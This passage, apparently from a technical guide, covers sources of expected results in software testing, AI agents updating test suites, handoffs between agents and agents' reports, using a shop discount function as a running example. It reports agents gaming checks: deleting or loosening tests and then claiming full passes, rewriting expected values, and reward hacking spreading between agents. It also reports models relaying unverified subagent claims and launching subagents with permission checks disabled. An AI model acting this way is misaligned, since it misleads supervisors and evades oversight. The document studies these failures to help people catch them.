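An expected result is most useful when it comes from a source other than the code under test. It can come from several sources, and each can settle a different question about the discount function.

| Source | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | "€100 or more" means that an order of €100 costs €90 | Cases the text omits or describes loosely |
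| Examples approved by people | A manager confirms the price of an order of €100 | Orders nobody asked about, such as one with two discount codes |
| Properties that must always hold | The discounted price never exceeds the original price | Where the discount starts |
| An earlier trusted version | The change altered the price of an order of €100 | Whether the developer meant to alter it |
| A second implementation | The two programs disagree at €100, so at least one needs checking | Which is wrong, and any fault they share |

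**Requirements.** Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested requirements as a source of expected results on ten real bugs from a Java library. They gave five models a plain-language requirement for each bug, without the code, and asked for a program that would produce the expected results. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' own interpretation in 89% of test cases on average, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, in 66%. All five models got one bug entirely right, and all five failed on another, which involved choosing a number type by counting digits. The pilot is small, and its setting is favourable because the researchers wrote each requirement after seeing how developers had fixed the bug. A real requirement may not mention the case that matters. For example, if the shop's rule is "discount on large orders", no model can derive from it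 the order size at which the discount starts.

**Examples approved by people.** A person can fill such a gap if asked the right question. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a proposed result is right. For the discount, it would ask about an order of €100 and skip €50, where both versions agree. The paper reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it.

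Handing people a finished test file works less well. In the user study from *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), participants answered design questions and a tool generated tests from their answers, but they rarely read the tests closely. Some used the test names as a list of things to try by hand. A supervisor is therefore likely to get more from five questions about doubtful cases than from a request to approve 500 tests. The approved answers also have to be stored where the agent can't later edit them.

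**Properties.** A property is a statement about the output that must hold for every valid input. A property-based test checks it on many generated inputs, so nobody has to supply each expected result. A test of a plausible property can still miss a fault or fail on correct code. "The price is never negative and never exceeds the original amount" is true of both `total` and the faulty version, so testing it wouldn't reveal the fault. "A larger order never costs less than a smaller one" is false for this shop, where an order of €99 costs €99 and an order of €100 costs €90, so a test of that property would fail on correct code.

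Documentation is a good source of properties to test, and agents can now use it to find real bugs in difficult software. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran such an agent on ten programs, including databases and compilers. The documentation stated the property behind 78% of the agent's tests. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated other people's reports. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a response. On the 100 problems in *PBT-Bench* (2026), which also require properties from documentation, the best agent found 83% of the planted bugs. All sixteen combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5%, so different agents missed different bugs.

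*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) introduced the agent that Naziri and colleagues used. When a test fails, the agent decides whether it has found a bug or written a bad test, and it revises the test if it was bad. This is better than discarding every failure, but a wrong decision can still hide a fault or waste a maintainer's time. In its first trial, the agent reported 984 likely bugs in Python packages, and the researchers judged 28 of a sample of 50 to be real.

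A generated test can take its expected result from an earlier version of the code. A system at Meta generates tests that pass on the code before a risky change and fail on the code after it. A failure shows that behaviour changed, but most changes are deliberate. Automatic filters reduced the number of failures that people had to review by about 70%. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team then sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. A success rate of one in five is acceptable because engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

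The method depends on the earlier version being right. If the shop has always wrongly charged full price at €100, the old and new code give the same result and no test fails. When somebody corrects the boundary, a test based on the old version fails and flags the correction as a new fault. This is another fault-enforcing test, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) lists its failure among the possible false alarms.

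A test's expected result can come from comparing several implementations of the same program, which coding agents have made easy to produce. Agreement between versions is most convincing if they fail independently, but in practice they often fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this in 1986, when they had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents in three programming languages, using a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them.

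Comparing versions still reduced failures. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. In the worst groups, at least two versions shared a fault, and the vote gave the wrong answer on 419 inputs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) warns that the input may also fall outside the specification. Every version of `total` might return −100 for an order of −€100, but their agreement wouldn't settle whether the shop should accept such an order.

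## Rewriting the test suite when the software changes

An expected result that has been correct for years can become wrong when, for example, a shop changes its prices. A test agent can often get the suite to pass again, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests still check the same things.

### Four ways to change a test

Updating a test suite can involve four operations. All have legitimate uses, but any of them can leave every test passing while the suite checks less.

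| Operation | Legitimate use | How the purpose can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a locator or a call | The "Buy" button has moved, or a function has a new name | The repaired test clicks a different button or calls a different function |
| Changing an expected value | The shop has changed its discount | The new value comes from a faulty program |
| Deleting a test | The feature no longer exists | The feature still exists, but nothing checks it |
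| Regenerating a suite | Developers have restructured the program | The new suite omits cases that the old one covered |

After either of the first two operations, a reviewer can see the old line next to the new one. A deletion is easier to overlook. Regeneration may change every line of a file, so comparing the two versions line by line is little help. A lost test is a valid test in the old suite that has no counterpart in the regenerated one. Because it no longer exists, it can't fail and alert the reviewer.

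Leaving a test unchanged can also be a mistake, because a stale test still passes but no longer checks the behaviour its author intended.

### Self-healing interface tests

A test of a web page finds the button or link it has to click by using a locator, an instruction such as "the link in the second item of the top bar". A redesign can break the locator even though the page still works as before. Self-healing tools, such as Playwright's healer, try to repair these broken tests automatically.

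Some locators still find an element after the software changes, but it is the wrong one. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (2025) describes a locator for a button that started a phone call. After a redesign, it found a "Support" button instead. The test continued down the wrong path, and any failure would come later, far from its cause. A repair tool that picks the wrong button can create the same problem, and if the remaining checks are loose, the test may never fail.

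A repair rate therefore means little without a definition of "repaired". In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) analysed 300 consecutive reports from a prototype that wrote, ran and repaired interface tests for a large business application. The tests fell into ten families of scenarios, and seven families ended with all their remaining tests passing. But in one of the seven, the agent had replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that accepted almost any value. In another, it had deleted a navigation test it couldn't fix, and the report then showed a 100% pass rate. If these two families are counted as failures, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%.

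This was one prototype, and Lee alone classified the results, so the percentages can't be generalized to commercial products. But a supervisor can still ask a vendor whether a deleted or skipped test counts as repaired, and whether anyone compared the checks before and after. *ReproBreak* (2026) presents a collection of broken locators that researchers can rerun, and proposes using it to evaluate repair tools and AI agents on the same cases, which could make such comparisons easier.

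### Tests that still pass but need changing

A broken locator gives the agent a failure to investigate. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when there is no failure. They collected 314 code changes from ten Java projects, gave agents the changed program with its old tests, and had them identify and update the tests that needed attention. The researchers then compared the agents' choices with the tests that the projects' developers had changed or added.

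| Type | Meaning | Share the agents found | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | An old test fails after the change | 68% | 60% |
| Stale | An old test passes, but the developer updated it | 42% | 36% |
| Missing | The developer added a test for new behaviour | 45% | 53% |

The F1 score also falls when an agent changes tests that the developers left alone. All seven combinations of agent and model scored between 45.7% and 49.4% overall, so choosing a different one would have made little difference.

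One of the changes shows why stale tests are hard to find. The Java library jsoup, which reads and prints web pages, changed how it indents some elements. Three tests failed, and the agents that Shang and colleagues examined in detail fixed all three. A fourth test, `unwrap`, removed the line breaks from the output before comparing it, so the change in layout couldn't affect it. The developer rewrote this test to check the layout as well, but none of those agents touched it, even though their instructions had warned that passing tests alone weren't enough. Shang and colleagues describe the agents as working in an "execute-fail-fix" loop, and `unwrap` had no failure for them to fix.

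Finding stale tests was the main difficulty. Once an agent had found one, the update was often a small change to an assertion. A simple search for tests that directly use the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, more than any agent did, but it also produced over 39,000 false alarms across all types. The developers' own edits served as the answer key, so some of the agents' sensible changes will have counted as mistakes. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between stale and breaking tests, since the same rule applied to both.

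New tests can also miss the change they are supposed to check. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) required each new test to pass on the new version of a program and fail on the old one. The best agents managed this 77.5% of the time. In 17% to 20% of cases, depending on the agent, the tests passed on both versions and so did not detect the change.

Wang and colleagues also had agents update old tests that the change had broken. The best success rate was 74.6%, where success meant only that the updated test passed on the new version. The passing tests detected only about 45% of the faults planted in the relevant code. These figures don't show how many updates preserved the purpose of the original test.

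### What a regenerated suite loses

An agent that repairs tests one at a time starts from the old suite, but one that regenerates the suite may start from the code alone. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, tested this kind of regeneration with eight models and 22,374 program variants in Java and Python. For each model, they selected 100 programs for which it had written a fully passing suite. They then changed each program automatically and asked the model, in a new session, to write another suite with high coverage.

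Some changes altered what the program did, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or ending a loop one step early. Others, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else` branch, preserved its behaviour. The original suites had about 13 tests on average and covered 76.1% of the branches.

| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines changed | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| New tests per suite | 9.7 | 11.8 |
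| Lost tests per suite | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| Old and new tests that matched | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| Branch coverage of the new suite | 60.6% | 69.2% |

The second column is more worrying. The programs' behaviour had not changed, so every old test was still valid, yet the models replaced most of them and the new suites covered less.

Part of this loss probably wasn't caused by the changes. A model rarely writes the same suite twice, and Haroon and colleagues didn't measure how much a suite varies when the program stays the same. They had also selected programs on which the first suite did well, so a second attempt was likely to do worse. Their definition of a lost test is also coarse, because it matches tests by the lines of code they run. `total(50)` and `total(99)` would match if they ran the same lines, although only the second checks the edge of the discount. A test that checks the same behaviour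 through different lines counts as lost.

The failing tests are harder to interpret. After changes to the programs' behaviour, the models wrote 119,163 tests, of which 23,977 failed. Of the failing tests, 23,737 (99%) passed on the original program and ran the changed code. One original program read a number `n`, then `n` words, and counted the distinct words. The changed version stopped after `n-1` words. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct words and an expected output of 10, but the changed program printed 9.

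Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing familiar programs instead of reading the code they were given. That may well be right, but the study defines the changed program as correct without giving the model a requirement that specifies the new behavior. A loop that stops one word early looks like a mistake, and if it were one, the failing test would have caught it. A model that sees only the code can't reliably avoid both writing tests that reject intended changes and writing tests that enforce faults.

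The programs were also short and self-contained, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Most importantly, no model was given the old suite or a description of the change. An agent on a real project normally has both, and a supervisor should make sure it uses them.

### What agents change in real projects

Agents in real projects seem to leave old tests unchanged more often than they replace them. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, including 18,375 that visibly involved agents. The researchers compared pull requests of similar size within the same repository, because projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents.

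Per 100 pull requests, those with agent involvement added tests in about 7 to 10 more cases than those without, modified existing tests in 5 to 8 fewer, and deleted tests in 1 to 4 fewer. Within a typical repository, the two groups changed test code in 55.0% and 45.8% of pull requests. Across all repositories combined, the shares were almost equal, 60.1% against 59.4%, because agents were more common in projects that tested less. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found more additions and fewer modifications when code and tests changed together, in a sample covering four programming languages, but it did not separate the repositories.

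These are associations, and people may give agents the tasks that call for new tests. A low rate of modification can also be good, since an untouched test can't lose its purpose through a bad edit. But the low rate, together with the results of Shang and colleagues, suggests that stale tests will accumulate unless somebody asks for their removal. Milanese and colleagues recommend asking agents explicitly to review the existing tests linked to the code they change.

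They also found that 0.79% of the tests modified with agent involvement lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% of other modified tests. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some of the tests may have kept their checks in a separate helper function. A reviewer can quickly check whether a test has lost all its assertions, but this misses tests that were weakened in less obvious ways.

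### Comparing two suites on two versions

A supervisor can find many of these losses by keeping the old suite and the old program, which any version control system does anyway. The procedure has five steps:

1. Match each old test to a new test of the same behaviour, and list the old tests left over.
2. Run both suites on both versions of the program.
3. Interpret each combination of results.
4. Compare the mutation scores.
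5. Link every test to a requirement.

Wang and colleagues ran old and new tests on old and new code in this way to build their benchmark. The results can mean the following:

| Test | Old program | New program | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Passes | Passes | The behaviour is unchanged, or the test is stale |
| Old | Passes | Fails | Somebody changed the behaviour deliberately, or the change introduced a fault |
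| Old | Fails | Either | The test or its environment was already broken |
| New | Passes | Passes | The test checks behaviour that didn't change, or checks very little |
| New | Fails | Passes | The test depends on the change, whether or not the change is right |
| New | Passes | Fails | The test reflects the old behaviour, or has found a new fault |
| New | Fails | Fails | The test is wrong, or both versions have the same fault |

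The shop's discount function can serve as an example. Suppose the shop now rejects negative amounts, and a developer has corrected the earlier mistake, so that an order of exactly €100 gets its discount. The shop then introduces a second discount of 20% for orders of €200 or more. While adding it, the developer makes the old mistake again:

```
def total(amount):
    if amount < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative amount")
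    if amount >= 200:
        return amount * 0.8
    if amount > 100:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

The third condition should be `>=`. An agent regenerates the ten-test suite from this code and reports that all ten new tests pass. The old suite also passed on the old program. The other two runs, the old suite on the new code and the new suite on the old program, are more informative.

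| Old test | On the new program | Matching new test | On the old program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total(0) == 0` | Passes | Same | Passes |
| `total(50) == 50` | Passes | Same | Passes |
| `total(99) == 99` | Passes | Same | Passes |
| `total(100) == 90` | **Fails** | `total(100) == 100` | **Fails** |
| `total(110) == 99` | Passes | Same | Passes |
| `total(150) == 135` | Passes | Same | Passes |
| `total(200) == 180` | **Fails** | `total(200) == 160` | **Fails** |
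| `total(500) == 450` | **Fails** | `total(500) == 400` | **Fails** |
| `total(1000) == 900` | **Fails** | None | |
| `total(-5)` gives an error | Passes | None | |
| None | | `total(190) == 171` | Passes |
| None | | `total(300) == 240` | **Fails** |

The four old tests that fail on the new program need attention, as does the lost test for negative amounts. The tests for €200, €500 and €1,000 fail because of the 20% discount. The €1,000 test is also lost, but this matters little because the new tests for €300 and €500 check the same rate.

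The supervisor should restore the test for negative amounts, because it still passes on the new program and the shop still rejects negative amounts. The old test for €100 has found a fault, because the new discount doesn't apply to an order of that size. The test that replaced it fails on the old program and passes on the new one. Wang and colleagues' benchmark would count that as a success, because the result depends on the change.

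The mutation scores give a different view of the same suites. Each suite runs on its own version of the program:

| Planted fault | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Reject zero as well as negative amounts | Detected | Detected |
| Remove the check for negative amounts | Detected | Missed |
| Swap `>=` and `>` at €100 | Detected | Detected |
| Change the 10% discount to 20% | Detected | Detected |
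| Change `>=` to `>` at €200 | Not applicable | Detected |
| Change the 20% discount to 10% | Not applicable | Detected |

The score falls from four out of four to five out of six, and the missed fault shows which test was lost. The third row is misleading, though, because swapping `>` for `>=` at €100 corrects the new program. The change still counts as a detected fault because it makes the new suite's check `total(100) == 100` fail. A mutation score is calculated as if the current program were correct, so tests that enforce the program's mistakes can raise the score.

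Linking the tests to requirements catches this error directly, because `total(100) == 100` contradicts the rule that orders from €100 get 10% off. It also shows that no new test covers the rule against negative amounts. It can also expose a stale test that passes in every run. For example, a test named `test_highest_discount` that checks `total(150) == 135` was accurate while 10% was the highest discount, but now it passes without checking the highest discount.

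The procedure is more awkward when a function's name or inputs have changed, because the old tests fail on the new program for that reason alone. A small adapter that translates the old calls into new ones usually solves this, but somebody has to check the adapter too. In a suite of 1,400 tests, software can run the tests and do much of the matching. The supervisor can then start with the lost tests and those whose results or expected values changed. That list will not include stale tests, so at least a sample of the tests that run the changed code also needs to be checked against the requirements.

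### When the agent says the test is wrong

Suppose the agent had kept the old suite, seen `total(100) == 90` fail, and announced that it was rewriting the test because the test was wrong. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, the testing trainer Gil Zilberfeld (2026) found seven such announcements in the log of a single build. The agent may be right, but the code may be wrong instead, or both may be wrong, or the test may never run the code it is supposed to check. One of Zilberfeld's tests was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, but the race never occurred.

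Zilberfeld regards only the test run itself as proof, because the agent's reasoning is hidden and may differ the next time. But a failing run shows only that the test and the program disagree. To find out which is wrong, a supervisor can first run the test on the old version. If it passes there, the program's behaviour has changed, and someone needs to say whether they intended the change. A newly written test has no earlier results to compare, so its expected value has to come from a requirement or from a person who knows the answer. If the agent says that the test doesn't run the relevant code, the supervisor can plant a fault in that code and see whether the test detects it.

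Lee concludes that a person should approve any change to an assertion or to the set of tests. A practical version of this rule lets the agent propose a new expected value but leaves the old test failing until someone accepts a reason other than the program's output. The agent can cite the new 20% discount for the test at €200, and the supervisor can approve that change in seconds. The test at €100 keeps failing because the agent can cite only the code.

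## Work handed from one agent to another

The agent that explains a changed test to the supervisor may not be the one that changed it. On large jobs, an agent often passes parts of the work to subagents, which report back to it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, describes hours-long audits of large programs with parallel subagents and little oversight. The supervisor usually reads only the first agent's account of the work.

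### From the request to the merged result

Suppose a supervisor asks a test agent to check the shop's new 20% discount, and the agent delegates the checkout tests to a subagent.

| Step | What happens | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The supervisor asks for tests in euros and pounds, including orders paid with gift cards | Nothing yet |
| Instructions | The first agent writes: "Test the new discount at checkout, including gift cards" | Part of the scope: pounds |
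| Context | The subagent receives the code and the old tests, but not the pricing rules | The source for the expected results |
| Work | The subagent has no login for the gift card service, so it uses a mock. One test fails, then passes on a second run | Nothing, if a log records both runs |
| Return | The subagent writes: "All 14 tests pass, with gift cards mocked" | The uncertainty about the test that failed once |
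| Report | The first agent tells the supervisor: "The discount works at checkout, including with gift cards" | The assumption that the real service behaves like the mock |

Each message leaves out only a little. But the supervisor ends up believing that the discount works in pounds and with real gift cards, even though no agent has tested either.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways such an exchange can fail. The sender gives wrong information, the receiver misreads correct information, or the sender omits something and the receiver fills it in instead of asking. The subagent above filled in missing information when it took the pricing rules from the code. The paper also cites a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. That category included agents whose actions didn't match their own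 reasoning, so the share caused by bad handovers alone must be smaller.

In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office work, agents repeatedly did their own part correctly but never passed the task on. One agent working as a developer, for example, completed its engineering steps but didn't hand the task to the next role. Other agents did delegate but left out information that the next agent needed. A missing handover is hard to spot in a final report because the agent that should have done the work has nothing to report.

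### Four levels of interaction

In 2018, Enoiu and Frasheri considered what test agents should expect from each other, adapting four levels of interaction from Frasheri's earlier work on agents. At the lowest level, an agent broadcasts information, such as its running time or coverage, and expects no reply. At the second, one-to-one dialogue, it asks another agent for information, such as its fault history, and expects an answer. At the third, one-to-one delegation, it hands another agent a task, such as covering a certain part of the code. The fourth extends dialogue and delegation to several agents, either in a chain (A asks B, and B asks C) or in parallel (A asks B and C separately).

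When an agent delegates work, the response also has to include evidence of execution, such as the input parameters used. A list of inputs would have shown the first agent in the shop example that every order was in euros. This evidence matters even more in a chain, where A may otherwise receive only B's summary of C's summary. When A asks several agents at once, it also has to notice any work that none of them thought was theirs.

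### What "no failures" can leave out

Evidence of execution helps only if somebody compares it with the task. Enoiu describes a scenario in which the requirements of an industrial control system have changed. Agent A detects the change, regenerates the boundary tests, which check values at the edges of the allowed ranges, and asks agent B to check how inputs interact. B reports no failures, but its evidence covers only single interaction cases. Agent C flags that an important interaction is still untested, a gap that the summary does not show.

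Enoiu gives no numbers, so suppose the system controls a pump and has six on/off settings: manual control, remote access, a backup pump, power saving, a muted alarm and service mode. The emergency stop works when only one of manual control and the backup pump is on, but when both are on, it stops only the main pump.

To find faults like this one, testers check each pair of settings in all four combinations: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. Six settings form 15 pairs, so there are 15 × 4 = 60 pairwise combinations.

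B runs a baseline test with all six settings off, then six tests that each switch on one setting. The baseline covers "both off" for all 15 pairs. The other six tests cover the 30 combinations in which exactly one setting of a pair is on. Together, the seven tests cover 45 of the 60 combinations. B never has two settings on together, so it misses the other 15, including the one with the fault.

Six well-chosen tests, one fewer than B ran, can cover all 60:

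| Test | Manual | Remote | Backup | Saving | Mute | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | On | On | On | – | – | On |
| 3 | On | On | – | On | – | – |
| 4 | On | – | On | – | On | – |
| 5 | – | On | – | On | On | On |
| 6 | – | – | On | On | On | On |

Test 1 covers the case where both settings are off, for every pair. Each setting is on in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five must overlap, so any two settings are on together at least once. Because the groups are of the same size but differ, each setting is also on at least once while the other is off. Tests 2 and 4 both switch on manual control and the backup pump, so either would find the fault.

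A count of failures means little without a list of what B tried. B's report was true, and B could truthfully have added that it had tested every setting both on and off. If B had written "45 of 60 combinations, none with two settings on", A would have known what B had not tested.

The better set still can't cover every combination of three settings, because there are 160 and each test covers only 20. If a test fails with four settings on, somebody has to work out which of them caused the failure. B's tests are better for that, and running both sets takes only 12 tests because they share the baseline.

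C had noticed the problem, but a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Enoiu's examples of relying too much on test agents include trusting that another agent handled a subtask correctly and assuming that an agent will ask for human help when it needs it. An agent that merges three reports might easily let the two favourable ones outweigh C's. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies failures in agent discussions that ended in a wrong answer, recommends preserving disagreement and checking evidence, with human review when the stakes are high.

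### Claims that an agent passes on unchecked

A could have caught B's omission by reading the evidence before reporting to the supervisor. Current models don't always do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which compared a draft of the card's alignment section with Anthropic's internal records. The review noted that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study subagents in future assessments, but it didn't publish how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims.

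Opus 5.5 came out two months later. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), early testers found it better at delegating work and checking results. One tester left it working unattended across six code repositories for more than 18 hours. These impressions are encouraging, but a supervisor can't use them to determine which claims in a particular report the first agent has checked.

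### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share work can also pick up bad methods from each other. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to pass without doing the task. They trained small models on programming problems with a flawed automatic grader until the models learned to cheat, then showed other models some of the cheating models' work as examples.

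Cheating rates varied widely by model. When the examples came from the more contagious of two cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its own submissions after seeing three examples and in 85% after seeing ten. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. Cheating also spread through shared memory and through written plans that contained no code. Some agents that assigned work preferred the cheating model to an honest version of it, apparently because of the cheating model's record of passes.

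Hu and colleagues derived a condition for when cheating grows as each agent learns from the one before:

**R = k × θ ÷ u**

Here *k* is the number of earlier submissions that an agent sees, *θ* is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is the chance that it solves the problem honestly when none of them is. While cheats are rare, they die out if *R* is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1. Suppose an agent sees five submissions and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If it can solve 80% of the problems honestly, *R* is 5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6. If it can solve only 30% honestly, *R* rises to about 1.7. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so cheating is most likely to spread on tasks that the agents find hard.

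Rejecting a cheat doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. When teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the record still showed agents a method that worked, and 59 of 172 agents who saw the cheats there also cheated.

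Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Warnings had much less effect once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. It was 32% in the comparison group, which had not seen a cheat.

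Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. All the OpenAI models Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues had found Claude Opus 4.7 far more susceptible than GPT-5.5, so a ranking from one set of tasks and model versions may not apply to another. Neither study shows how common the problem is in ordinary teams, because Hu and colleagues trained their models to cheat and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But the findings suggest removing rejected work from the files that other agents read, while keeping a copy for the supervisor.

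### A delegation record

Much of what went missing in the shop and the pump examples could have survived in a short form that travels with the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields so that software can check that nothing is missing. A record for agent B's task might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who checks it |
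|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find faults that appear when two settings interact | The supervisor, against the original request |
| Scope | All 60 pairwise combinations of the six settings, on the current version | A script that counts the combinations |
| Permissions | Run the simulator, with no access to the real pump | The system that grants access |
| Evidence required | For each test, the settings, the expected result and its source, the actual result and the run it came from | Agent A, which also reruns a sample |
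| Exclusions | Combinations of three or more settings | The supervisor |
| Unresolved items | The requirements don't say whether remote access should work in service mode, so the expected results of tests 2 and 5 are uncertain | The supervisor |

Agent A fills in the first four fields and any planned exclusions before B starts. B adds the evidence, anything it couldn't do and any open questions. A then has to copy the exclusions and unresolved items into its report without shortening them. If C objects, A includes the objection too. A supervisor with 50 subagents can then read the exclusions and unresolved items, even though reading 50 full records isn't feasible.

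The evidence field follows a suggestion in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which studied pairs of models solving puzzles together. Applied to programming, its rule for grounding claims requires any statement about a test result to name the file or run it came from. Another failure in the puzzles was that the agent that proposed an answer also confirmed it, when its partner should have worked it out again. This is a reason for A to rerun some of B's tests instead of asking B whether it is sure.

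Something other than an agent needs to enforce the permissions field. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with permission checks disabled. These cases and other ways of getting around safeguards together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. A subagent should therefore get a login that can't reach the real pump.

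A complete form can still contain false or useless entries. B could write "all interactions" under scope and attach its seven tests, and software that checks only for empty fields would accept the form. The script in the table is more reliable because it calculates coverage from the runs.

### A separate agent to check the work

A team can also give the checking to an agent that had no part in the work. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, such checking agents blocked most cheats. When their rejections went back to the programmer, every checking agent reduced the number of cheats that got through, in several cases to zero or nearly zero. But even the strictest rejected some honest solutions. Most also accepted more cheats when they could see that the submission had passed the automatic grader. The checking agent should therefore judge the work before it sees whether the tests passed.

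Mythos 5's review of the Opus 5 card is a more open-ended example. Mythos 5 found that a topic was missing because it could compare the draft with internal records. With only the draft, it would have been much less likely to find the omission.

Two similar models may also make the same mistake. Suppose an agent misses one gap in ten, and so does the agent that checks it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss one gap in a hundred. If they always miss the same gaps, the rate remains one in ten. The actual rate is probably somewhere between the two. The AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues compared failed together more often than independent ones would have, but the experiment didn't cover reviews, so it doesn't show how often a checking agent misses the same gaps as the agent it checks.

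Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but giving the checking agent different information is probably just as important. An agent that receives B's seven tests and is asked whether they are correct can truthfully say yes. It may find the 15 missing combinations if it receives the requirements and has to list the interactions that need testing, before opening B's work. For gaps that software can count, the script is better still, because it doesn't tend to miss the same things a language model does.

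## What the agent reports about its work

Scripts and checking agents can compare a report with the evidence behind it, but a supervisor often sees only the report. The report is usually a few sentences at the top of a pull request, summarizing a log that may run to thousands of lines. Some of the omitted details would have changed the supervisor's decision.

### From a test log to "all tests pass"

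Suppose the shop has 1,400 tests, and a test agent checks the new 20% discount overnight. It selects the 320 tests that involve pricing or checkout, and 312 of them pass on the first attempt. The agent skips five because it has no login for the gift card service. One test times out. Another, which places two orders at the same moment, fails and then passes on a second attempt. The last one fails because `total` gives no discount at exactly €100. The agent corrects the code and reruns the 40 pricing tests, which all pass. It then reports, "The new discount works and all tests pass."

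| What dropped out | What the log contains | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tests never selected | 1,080 of the 1,400 | The change may have broken invoices or refunds |
| Skipped tests | Five, all with gift cards | The discount may not work with gift cards |
| Timeouts | One, for an order of 500 items | The test neither passed nor failed |
| Retries | A failure followed by a pass | Two customers ordering at once may pay the wrong price |
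| The version tested | 280 tests that never ran on the corrected code | The correction may have broken checkout |
| Doubts | A note that the pricing rules don't cover discounts on gift card orders | Somebody has to decide |

A timeout or a crash is easy to misreport because most people expect only a pass or a failure. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) treats a check that never reached its target as "unknown". In one of the paper's cases, an agent repairing Django, a framework for building websites, broke a function that the test runner calls at startup, so both requested checks crashed before reaching a test. The agent still reported the problem as fixed. Three attempts with another model also broke the startup but ended without a claim of success.

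An agent can also change its tests and then report that they all passed. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a run in which an agent tested a search pattern it had written and got 32 passes and one failure. The agent decided that the failing test's expected result was wrong, ran a new set of tests with different expected results, got 39 passes and reported that all tests passed. The pattern then failed the benchmark's own test.

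### How retries hide a failure

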